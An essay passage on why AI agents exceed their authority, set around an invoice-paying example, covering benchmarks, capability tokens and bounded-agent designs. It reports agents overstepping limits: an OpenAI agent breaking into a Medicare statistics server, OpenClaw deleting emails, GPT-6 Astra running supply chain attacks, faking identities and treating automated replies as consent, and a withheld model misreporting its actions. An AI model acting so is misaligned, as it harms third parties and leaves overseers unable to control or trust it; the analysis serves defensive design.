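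In that one episode, an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and took the slot. Neither gate could block this, because the agent had changed only its own record. Something similar could happen if a company had one agent paying invoices and another paying staff expenses from the same account. The invoice agent could mark all its payments "urgent" and use up the money first. Every payment would be within the agent's scope, so a gate could catch the problem only by comparing each claim of urgency with the due date on the invoice.

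Kanchi concludes that enforcing scope and preventing harm are separate guarantees. The argument is sound, but one missed deadline is little evidence of how often the difference matters. A single researcher did the study, using two simulated environments with two agents each. It provides better evidence of what triggers interference than of how common interference is in working companies.

### Cases outside the laboratory

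On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that this was part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

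The agent found that the site's server carried out instructions sent through its public reporting interface without requiring an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describing the impact as "relatively minor".

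The agent did little harm, but it clearly overreached. Its task of looking up public figures didn't include breaking into a server, and it had received refusals that it could read. A software flaw had put the files within its reach (R), but nobody had granted it access to them, and the site's owners had never meant to allow it.

The case also suggests why quiet overreach is hard to count. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

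The example of the promotional emails also has a real counterpart. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. She wrote on X that the inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

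Zhang and colleagues include this kind of pressure in their benchmark, where a large amount of material crowds out an early detail about the task's limits. A gate avoids the problem because it stores the rule outside the conversation. If the mail tool had required approval for each deletion, the model could have lost track of the instruction without deleting anything.

### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI withheld

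AISI, the British institute whose agents had contacted real people during a hacking exercise, later tested GPT-6 Astra for such behaviour in a simulation before the model's release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which someone slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the results.

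GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. During its attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

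These rates don't predict how Astra will behave when a customer uses it for office work, because the task was hacking, the safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The rates also seem to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, though a model could improve on average across many tasks and still get worse at this one. Completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to overreach, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater ability. But AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, which suggests that ability isn't the whole explanation.

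In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (*'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*). Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model acted without asking users for permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when that might have been unsafe.

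The model also did not always accurately disclose what it had done, which made this worse (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The bookkeeper learns what her agent did mainly from its report, so if the agent pays the €1,400 invoice but lists it as unpaid, she may pay it again. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that oversight should rely on records that nobody can modify instead of on the agent's own account. For invoices, that means checking the report against the bank statement.

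### Training and clearer instructions

Training is the most direct remedy, because a model that reliably kept to its task would do so even where no gate exists. This is difficult, Jain said in the interview relayed by Reporter.gr, because OpenAI also wants its models to avoid "laziness", which means giving up when they meet an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on laziness but got worse at staying within scope.

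Results from one model don't prove that the first change caused the second, but they could easily be connected. A broken link and a refused login both stop the agent from getting a document. Looking for another copy is sensible after a broken link but may be overreach after a refused login. Training that only rewards finishing the job would encourage persistence in both cases, so the training examples have to teach the difference between an obstacle and a refusal.

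Clearer instructions take less effort, and Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Overeager Coding Agents* using OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 harmless requests to coding agents. In a typical request, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a company's production passwords. Deleting the rubbish completes the task, but several agents also deleted the password file. The researchers cite worse accidents in real use, including a coding agent that erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

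In a preliminary set of 76 scenarios, each request came in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. The researchers ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Overreach with the consent paragraph | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

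Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning to people who design tests, because an agent that reads a list of boundaries no longer has to work them out. The result is encouraging for users, since one paragraph prevented most of the overreach, but the effect may be much smaller in general. In the full benchmark, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Astra's behaviour after AISI rewrote its instructions is another reason not to rely on wording alone.

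*SNARE* (2026), another benchmark with almost the same name, found a higher rate of overreach, 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs. But its software deliberately devoted more of those runs to the scenarios that most often triggered overreach. This helps find weaknesses but makes the figure a poor estimate of how common they are.

Designers can also change the context around the instruction. Kanchi recommends against showing agents the actions they could take on other agents' resources alongside the payoffs of those actions, and against rewarding agents for outperforming others. Both changes are easy to make. An invoice agent has one less reason to pay the €1,400 if its menu never lists "pay overdue invoice, avoids late fee".

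### Asking for approval

The agent could also ask the user before it does anything doubtful. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The association between consulting the user and overreaching less often remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

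Asking may not have caused the reduction in overreach, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see, and they would overreach less in those tasks anyway. The user in these tests was also a language model that had a list of the unauthorised actions and was told to refuse them, whereas real users get tired, misread requests and change their minds.

OverEager-Bench appears to offer stronger evidence. OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask whether it should continue, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which proceed more freely, overreached in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures exclude runs that timed out.

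But OpenHands was also one of the three harnesses in AuthorizationBench, where their rates ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%. The large advantage in the first benchmark may depend on the kind of task or on how the researchers configured the software. The products also differ in many ways besides asking, and Qu and colleagues tested them with permission gates disabled, which is not how every customer uses them.

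Asking for permission protects nobody if the agent treats any reply as a yes. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, and they attacked less often than Astra. It is safer for the gate to hold an action until the principal approves that particular action, and to treat silence or a vague answer as a refusal.

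Each approval request takes some of the bookkeeper's time. If she has to approve thirty payments and examines each one properly, the agent saves her little time, and if she doesn't examine them, her approval adds little protection. It makes more sense for a gate to pass payments that clearly meet her rules and hold only the exceptions for her approval, such as a payment to a supplier who isn't on the list.

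After enough interruptions, users are tempted to click "always allow", which reduces the number of requests by turning one decision into a standing permission. If the bookkeeper clicks it to approve a €640 payment to the printer and the permission covers the whole payment tool, next month's €1,400 payment will go through without a request for approval. This expands the set of permitted actions (P), although she has delegated nothing new.

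An agent can also misjudge its scope because of a standing permission. The pressures in AuthorizationBench include a saved setting that conflicts with the current instruction and an old instruction that no longer applies. Suppose the bookkeeper once chose "always allow" for the caterer and now writes that she is disputing its bill. The software will still accept the payment, and the agent may treat the old setting as her consent.

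A button that granted a narrower permission would limit the damage. The permission could cover payments of up to €700 each to the printer's listed account until the end of December, and ordinary code could enforce those conditions. The bookkeeper would still have to withdraw the permission if she had a dispute with the printer in November, so the software should show her the standing permissions whenever she gives the agent a new task.

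## When allowed steps add up to a forbidden result

A roofer finishes a €4,000 job for the bookkeeper's company and sends five invoices of €800 each. The agent pays all five because the roofer is on the supplier list and each invoice is under the €1,000 limit.

A cumulative cap of the kind Ray analysed stops this version of the trick. With a cap of €1,000 per payee per month, the gate would allow the first €800 payment and block the second.

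But the roofer may have friends at four other firms on the list. If each of the five firms bills €800, every payee stays under the cap. A cap on the total for all suppliers doesn't help much. If the company normally pays €12,000 a month in small invoices, the cap has to be higher than that, and in a quiet month there is room for another €4,000. The cap per payee also causes trouble for honest suppliers. A cleaning firm that bills €300 a week exceeds it with the fourth invoice.

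The bookkeeper wanted to see any large purchase before the company paid for it. She set a limit on single invoices as a proxy for a limit on whole jobs, but an invoice doesn't have to include the job it belongs to.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Five payments can each be below €1,000 while their sum is well above it. Other properties can also hold for each part but not for the whole, including some that don't involve sums. Suppose one agent maintains the supplier list but can't pay anybody, and another pays the suppliers on the list but can't edit it. Neither can send money to a stranger alone, but they can do it together if the first adds the stranger to the list and the second then pays.

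*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden capability requires two others at once. The smallest example has three capabilities, and the paper describes its mathematics as deliberately simple. It also explains why a common kind of risk map misses the problem: the map links capabilities only in pairs, so it can't show that two are both necessary for a third. Linking editing the list to paying a stranger would wrongly flag the agent that maintains the list, but leaving out the link would miss the danger.

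The paper correctly concludes that better design of the separate agents can't fix this, but a company can still check what the agents can do together. Given a list of their capabilities and the rules for combining them, a program can find everything the group can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears, although writing down all the rules is the hard part.

The problem is much harder for agents that can run any program. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. If memory and running time are limited, the prediction is possible but can take impractically long.

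This result rules out a method that works for every agent, but not a proof about a particular agent with few tools. For example, a payment tool that accepts only an amount and an account number gives the agent no way to submit a program, so a gate can add up the amounts without predicting anything. The result is therefore a reason to give agents narrow tools where the job allows it.

People can also deliberately split a forbidden task into allowed steps. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers had presented their campaign to its model as separate, harmless-looking tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that harmful intent may become visible only when someone combines the subtasks' results. The paper's rule of splitting work until each piece is easy to verify doesn't protect against this, because every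 piece would pass.

### The confused deputy

Sometimes different parties take the steps, and one unintentionally lends its authority to another. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information.

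The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

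The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on both the customer's authority and its own, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file.

Hardy gives two objections to making the compiler refuse any file in its home directory. The directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote that part of the code, and some people might have a legitimate reason to send output there. Tymshare instead gave the compiler a command for choosing between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

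Hardy prefers capabilities, in an older and more technical sense than the one above. Such a capability is a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for one of her own files. She can't give it one for the billing file because she doesn't have one, and knowing the file's name doesn't provide it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

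The same thing can happen when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the company has a reader, which goes through the inbox and has no access to the bank, and a payer, which makes the payments that the reader requests. A forged email convinces the reader that the printer has a new account, and the reader asks the payer to send money there. The payer is now the deputy, because it has genuine permission to make a payment that the reader could not make itself. A gate that checks only whether the payer may make payments will allow this one.

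With capabilities, the payer would have no standing permission. The reader would start the job with one payment capability for each supplier on the list and would have to pass one to the payer with each request. It would have none for the forger's account, so the payer couldn't send money there. A forged invoice could still lead the reader to pass on the printer's capability for work the printer never did. Paying the printer is better than paying a thief, but the company would still be paying money it didn't owe.

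### How authority widens along a chain

Agents usually prove their permissions with a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as evidence of what the holder may do. Suppose an orchestrator holds a token for the whole accounting system and asks an executor to read one invoice. If the orchestrator passes on its token, the executor can do everything the orchestrator can. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for teams of agents, notes that a common type of signed token encourages this. Nobody can change the token after signing, so an agent has to pass on the whole token or nothing.

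The executor might instead use a token that belongs to the software it runs in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how the record then no longer identifies the user. The service can confirm which software made the call, but it can't connect the call to anything a person authorised. If that software serves the whole accounts department, an executor doing a task for the bookkeeper acts with the department's permissions.

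OAuth, the standard for giving outside programs access, also lets an agent ask the server that issued the token for a narrower one before each handover. *CAPMAS* points out that this requires a network request every time. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, the new token also carries no record of the original chain of authorisation.

### Credentials that each holder can only narrow

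A macaroon, a design from 2014, is a token that its holder can restrict without asking anybody. The service that issues the token uses a secret key to calculate a code from the token's text. Any holder can append a restriction, such as "only payments to the printer", and calculate a new code from that restriction, using the old code as the key. The holder then passes on the longer text and the new code, but not the old code.

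The recipient can't remove the restriction, because that would require the old code, which can't practically be worked out from the new one. When the service gets the token back, it repeats the whole calculation from its secret key. It accepts the token only if the final code matches and the request satisfies every restriction.

For the invoice job, the orchestrator might start with a token for payments of up to €1,000 from the company's account. It adds "only to the printer's listed account" and "at most €640" and gives the restricted token to an executor. If the executor then adds "at most €9,000", the €640 limit still applies. *CAPMAS* gives a similar example in which an orchestrator limits a token to one area of a company's data, and a manager agent makes it read-only before giving it to a database agent. Neither the orchestrator nor the manager needs to contact a server to add its restriction.

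*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests "delegation capability tokens" along these lines. In its example, an agent receives a token that only lets it read one project folder on Google Drive. Each agent further down the chain can add restrictions. The paper also proposes a system that cancels tokens along the whole chain when an agent starts behaving suspiciously. These are suggestions for future protocols, and the paper doesn't test them.

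The tokens could use macaroons or a newer design called Biscuit. Anyone who can check a macaroon can also create one, since checking and creating both require the secret key. Biscuit avoids this with public-key signatures, which let a service check a token without being able to issue one. According to *Vouchsafe* (2026), Biscuit tokens also contain a small logic language for stating the restrictions.

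The service has to check that each handover narrowed the authority. *AgentCap* (2026) specifies that a request for wider authority is malformed, and that the service must verify every link in the chain each time, including whether anybody has withdrawn it. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tried 15 kinds of tampering on a four-party chain they built for invented healthcare claims. Their system rejected 14 but accepted one that widened the scope, because the system checked which agents had handled the request, and in what order, but didn't compare their permissions.

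In a separate test, an intermediary that the system trusted raised the limit on a claim from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the new limit. Donno and colleagues conclude that the last agent must be able to verify what the original authoriser approved. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because all their checks together took about five milliseconds per request. That figure excludes network delays and comes from one computer.

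Even narrowing every token perfectly wouldn't stop the roofer. The orchestrator can give five executors a token each for a single payment of up to €800. Each token is narrower than the orchestrator's own, but together they allow €4,000. A token lists restrictions but doesn't show what the holders of other tokens have spent. To limit their combined spending, the bank or the gate has to keep one running total for all five.

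### Least autonomy

Companies can also look for dangerous combinations of permissions before any agent starts work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege isn't enough for this, because it covers one identity's permissions at a time. His alternative, least autonomy, covers the authority that could arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

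The theory starts from a tree of the company's resources. The company is at the root, at depth 0, with departments at depth 1, teams at depth 2 and single resources below them. To find the distance between two actions, one takes the resources they concern and finds the lowest point in the tree that includes both. If that point is at depth D, the distance is

1 / 2^(2D + 1).

The company's bank account belongs to the finance department and the staff medical files belong to the personnel department. These two branches meet only at the root, so D = 0 and the distance is 1/2. The bank account and the supplier list both belong to the payments team, so they meet at depth 2 and the distance is 1/32. A large distance means that somebody who can perform both actions has power in very different parts of the company.

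Parisel then multiplies the distance by a weight between 1 and 2, taken from the more sensitive of the two resources. With a weight of 1.75, the distances become 0.875 and about 0.055. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, and the weight at most doubles it, so the weights never reverse the order of pairs that meet at different levels.

The next step is to map which agents can influence each other. One agent has a possible link to another if it can write something the other can read. Agents that can exchange messages have possible links in both directions, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results. Parisel keeps a link only if the actions it connects are far enough apart to meet a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach through the remaining links.

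A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a limit the company has set.
- The company has explicitly approved every link.
- No group of agents can combine in certain harmful ways. For example, an agent that wants access to something mustn't be able to influence the agent that approves the access.

Parisel's invented company shows why the last condition is separate. One agent writes the evidence for a review, and another reads it and decides whether to release something to the first. Both agents stay within the distance limit and the company has approved the link, but the first agent could tailor the evidence to get a favorable decision. The other conditions catch different problems. For example, an agent with access to both legal records and audit evidence breaks the distance limit even if it has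 no contact with anyone.

This is a screening model for use at design time. A warning means that somebody should review the arrangement, but doesn't prove that an attack is feasible. Miller and Shapiro's calculation of authority was similarly limited, since its only possible results were "no" and "maybe". Parisel works through an example but doesn't test the theory on a real company.

The model can also miss real dangers, because resources that are close together in an organisation can still be dangerous to combine. The easiest way to steal from this company is to change the supplier list and pay from the bank account, yet the distance between the two is only 0.0625, even with the highest weight. The threshold in Parisel's example is about 0.22, so if one agent edited the list and another paid from the account, the model would show no link between them and wouldn't test whether they could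 combine. A lower threshold would include them, along with many harmless pairs that somebody would have to review.

The model doesn't cover the split invoices at all. All five payments use the same bank account, so the distance between them is zero. Parisel acknowledges that the model doesn't represent time, the order of actions or financial loss.

### Tracking history, checking effects and separating duties

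Catching the roofer requires looking at more than one payment. The gate could keep a longer history and search it for related invoices, such as several just under the limit or several from firms with the same address. This can reveal the link between the five payees if they have something in common. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that one adversary may create many seemingly unrelated identities. The supplier list makes it harder to use such identities to get paid, since a person has to add each firm.

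The more a history contains, the more useful it is and the more private information it exposes. A record of payments may be harmless, but an agent that handles all of the bookkeeper's mail would leave a record of everyone she writes to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* mentions cryptographic proofs that can confirm a fact about private data without revealing the data. These proofs take extra computing time, which the paper doesn't measure.

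Pattern searches also produce false alarms, which can far outnumber real cases, as they do for a judge at the gate. If the company has 200 suppliers and the search wrongly flags 2% of them each month, the bookkeeper gets 48 false alarms a year, perhaps alongside one real case.

Another remedy is to check the combined effect of the payments before making any of them. The agent prepares the whole month's run, and ordinary code matches each invoice to an order that somebody at the company placed. The code then adds up the invoices for each order and holds payment on any order whose total exceeds €1,000. The roofer's five invoices would add up to €4,000 for one roof, so the code would hold them. If four other firms had sent some of those invoices, they would match no order.

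This check comes closest to what the bookkeeper wanted, but suppliers must wait until the run ends. It also requires good records, because an honest supplier who mistypes an order number will trigger an alarm, and a small company may order half its work by phone. The checker needs access to orders as well as invoices, though the bookkeeper only needs to see the exceptions.

The company can also separate duties, so that no single person or agent can order work, add a supplier, approve the invoice and make the payment. The roofer would then have to deceive or recruit several people or agents. Separating duties protects privacy best because each party sees only part of the business, but it also means each might approve its own part without noticing that five invoices belong together.

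Separation, like voting, works only if the parties judge independently, and an agent that can message another may change its judgment. A human check is more independent but slower. For long chains of agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes fixed points at which an agent must accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the human principal.

| Remedy | Roofer bills alone | Roofer bills through five firms | Privacy | Delay | False alarms |
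|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track history | Caught | Caught only if the firms have something visible in common | Worst, since the record is long and detailed | Little, until an alarm needs review | Many |
| Check the combined effect | Caught if the invoices match one order | Caught if the other firms have no order | The checker sees orders and invoices | Payments wait for the whole run | Some, mostly from poor records |
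| Separate duties | Caught only if somebody sees the invoices together | Harder, since several parties must approve | Best, since each party sees only a part | Each approval adds a wait | Few, but many routine requests |

For a monthly payment run, checking the combined effect is probably the best option, because suppliers are used to waiting a few days and the bookkeeper gets one question about a €4,000 roof instead of thirty about single invoices. The check on orders would still fail if the roofer had persuaded the company to place five separate orders for the same roof. An agent that has to act within seconds can't wait for a batch, so its designers have to rely more on running totals and narrow permissions.

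## The case for building only bounded agents, and the case against

An agent that can only read invoices can't overpay one, however badly it goes wrong. This suggests building only agents that have narrow tasks, few permissions and a defined stopping point, and combining them for larger jobs.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed an early version of this idea for AI far more capable than people. He describes a collection of services, each doing one kind of task, such as translating a text. One of the services develops new ones, so the collection can eventually cover any task. Many researchers at the time instead imagined such AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

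His main example is engineering design. One component talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. People choose among the best designs. No component has the job of improving itself or of changing the world to suit a goal.

But a single language model can do all of these jobs, so in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler separates roles instead of abilities. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget. The same very capable model could fill every role. For the invoice job, one call to a model could propose this month's payments, another could look for duplicates and strange account numbers, and an agent could pay the approved list from an account holding €5,000.

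Drexler expects somebody to build unbounded agents unless others actively prevent it, but he doesn't conclude that people should build only bounded ones. The four premises below are a reconstruction of what that conclusion needs, and most of them are stronger than what he claims.

| Premise | What Drexler claims | What the argument also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable work can be divided into bounded tasks | Organisations already do complex work this way, and AI services can too | Very little |
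| Each bounded system can be assured separately | Stable products with one purpose are easier to test | Assurance that holds against an attacker |
| Assured parts can be joined safely | Problems between parts are easier to avoid than a self-modifying agent is to control | A way to show that a particular combination is safe |
| Developers will accept the cost | Open-ended agents offer no compelling extra value | Restraint even when competitors remove their limits |

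### Dividing the work

No single person could design and build an airliner, but a company can, because it divides the job among specialists. Drexler argues that an AI system doing the whole job would need the same divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them. Making the parts explicit therefore adds less complexity than it seems to.

Dividing a job into smaller tasks works well for processing monthly invoices, but it's harder for finding out why a company's website keeps failing, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Drexler's answer is a service that develops new services. He pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. When a task falls into a gap, a slower, more general service builds a new tile. For example, if an invoice arrived in Swiss francs, the system could develop and test a currency converter before anyone paid the bill.

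This moves part of the problem to the builder, which needs much broader abilities than anything it builds. Drexler acknowledges that a complete set of services could build dangerous agents as well as useful ones.

A designer can also bound a job without listing its steps. The agent investigating the website could have two hours, a copy of the server and no access to customer data. Such limits make the premise much easier to accept, but they provide less assurance than a list of allowed actions. An agent can do a lot of damage in two hours if the copy turns out to be connected to the real server.

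In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that limits may also make a system less capable. Gwern objects to "tool AI", which only provides information and leaves every action to people. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. According to Gwern, a system learns more efficiently when it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run.

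He adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool when action is useless and beat it when action helps. The same reasoning seems to count against bounded agents, since an unrestricted agent could always choose to stay within a narrow task.

But the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, as Gwern acknowledges. Agents in 2026 often haven't learned this. In Kanchi's experiments, some agents took an interfering action when it was listed with its payoff among their options. Many of Gwern's examples are also choices within the system, such as which part of an image to examine. An invoice agent can choose which part of a scan to reread without more access to the bank.

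### Assuring each part

Drexler expects narrow components to be easier to assure because developers can test a stable product extensively before anyone relies on it. He also expects that optimising components for efficiency will keep them on task, since any work outside the task, such as planning world domination, is wasted.

That may be right about daydreaming, but it doesn't cover most of the overreach that researchers have measured. An agent that gets around a refused login is still working on its task, and pressure for efficiency could reward the workaround.

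Testing also has limits, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, illustrate with ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most safety-critical systems to provide a quantitative guarantee instead. It would require three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
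- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the invoice job, the specification could forbid payments to any account that isn't on the supplier list. The world model would describe the list, the gate and the bank's payment service, but it wouldn't need to predict what strangers will write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing unpredictable people by the full set of things they might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The verifier could then show that the gate never forwards a payment to an unlisted account, whatever arrives in the inbox and whatever the language model proposes.

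The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model, especially when it contains people trying to break the system. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula is sound if ε is an upper limit, but an ε estimated from ordinary months will be too low once somebody attacks.

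They also argue that any AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is somewhat reassuring about superintelligence but not about invoice fraud, because a thief can find one plan that works without a model accurate enough to guarantee safety against every plan that might.

Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then check those assumptions, though they may still get them wrong. Even a valid proof would not have protected Hugging Face if it had relied on OpenAI's belief that its test environment was isolated. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want people to be able to audit the world model or monitor it while the system runs.

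A designer can also choose a domain small enough to model. According to the paper, engineers have hand-built world models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings they knew or could control. It describes safety specifications as routine in automated control, but harder to write as the setting becomes more open.

In the invoice job, the narrow approach works for account numbers and amounts, because the company controls both the list and the gate. It doesn't work for the rule that the company should pay only for completed work, because the agent can't tell from an email whether the work was done. A proof can cover what the agent sends to the bank, but not whether the company got what it paid for, which the bookkeeper also cares about.

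This approach is closely related to open agencies. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had already sketched a plan using the term in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In a note added in March 2024, he says that draft is largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He still considers the newer programme an open agency architecture.

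Verification remains a research problem in 2026. The July edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still includes both writing specifications and verifying systems against them. Current guarantees for agents are much narrower. Ray's proofs cover rules such as spending caps, and TACIT's compiler rejects programs that would leak data marked as secret. Both guarantees are useful because they hold even if the language model behaves badly.

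### Joining the parts

Drexler relies on independent checks to keep a collection of services safe. Different systems can review each other's proposals, and he thinks they could conspire to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of forged invoices would both miss only 0.01% of them. But as with voting, one convincing letter can fool both checks even if they don't collude. Shared mistakes are probably more common when the same AI model fills every role, as the open agency model allows.

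Drexler warns that linked services might begin to behave like an agent nobody intended to build, even if each service is safe on its own, and he calls for more research on how to avoid this. He also says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

He argues that these problems are easier to handle than a superintelligent agent that can modify itself. Even if he's right, his comparison doesn't show whether a company with an invoice agent would be safer with five linked agents or one agent behind a good gate. As the roofer's five invoices showed, somebody also has to state a rule for the combination and check it.

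This premise has the least support of the four. It holds for particular arrangements, such as several executors whose payments all go through one gate that keeps a running total. Nobody has shown that it holds for agents that can exchange free text and give each other work.

### Paying for the limits

Gwern's economic argument is that human involvement limits speed. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, no improvement in the AI can make the job more than 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed, so a competitor who removed the overseer would have a large advantage.

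Suppose the invoice agent works for 20 minutes and the bookkeeper then spends 40 minutes reviewing every payment. Speeding up the agent can make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster, and the temptation to skip the review grows as the agent improves. If she reviews only the exceptions, and this takes four minutes, the job takes 24 minutes and a faster agent could make it up to six times faster. So a bounded agent doesn't have to be slow if ordinary code can enforce most of its limits.

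Drexler makes a similar distinction between tactics and strategy. He accepts that competition will push people to let machines make rapid decisions, as in missile guidance and financial trading, but people can still take their time over the strategy those decisions follow. For example, the bookkeeper can set the rules once a month and let the agent apply them in seconds.

He also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because handing it over would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. But people who approve requests out of habit have only formal authority.

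Apart from the loss of speed, some defences against prompt injection reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Unrestricted agents are attractive because they are supposed to handle any task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The evidence on adoption supports this. The Singapore Consensus reports that companies released agents at a much faster rate in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, and it describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

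The same report notes that doubts about reliability and security now discourage organisations from adopting agents. A company that could demonstrate its agent's limits might gain customers. OpenAI also made a considerable sacrifice when it gave up a planned release because GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stay within its scope reliably enough. But the model it withheld was general-purpose, and OpenAI still sells other general-purpose models.

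*If Anyone Builds It* claims that developers can't just decide to make docile tools, because training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If the claim is right, a developer can't bound an agent just by training it for a narrow job. This is a good reason to put the limits outside the model, where they don't depend on its training.

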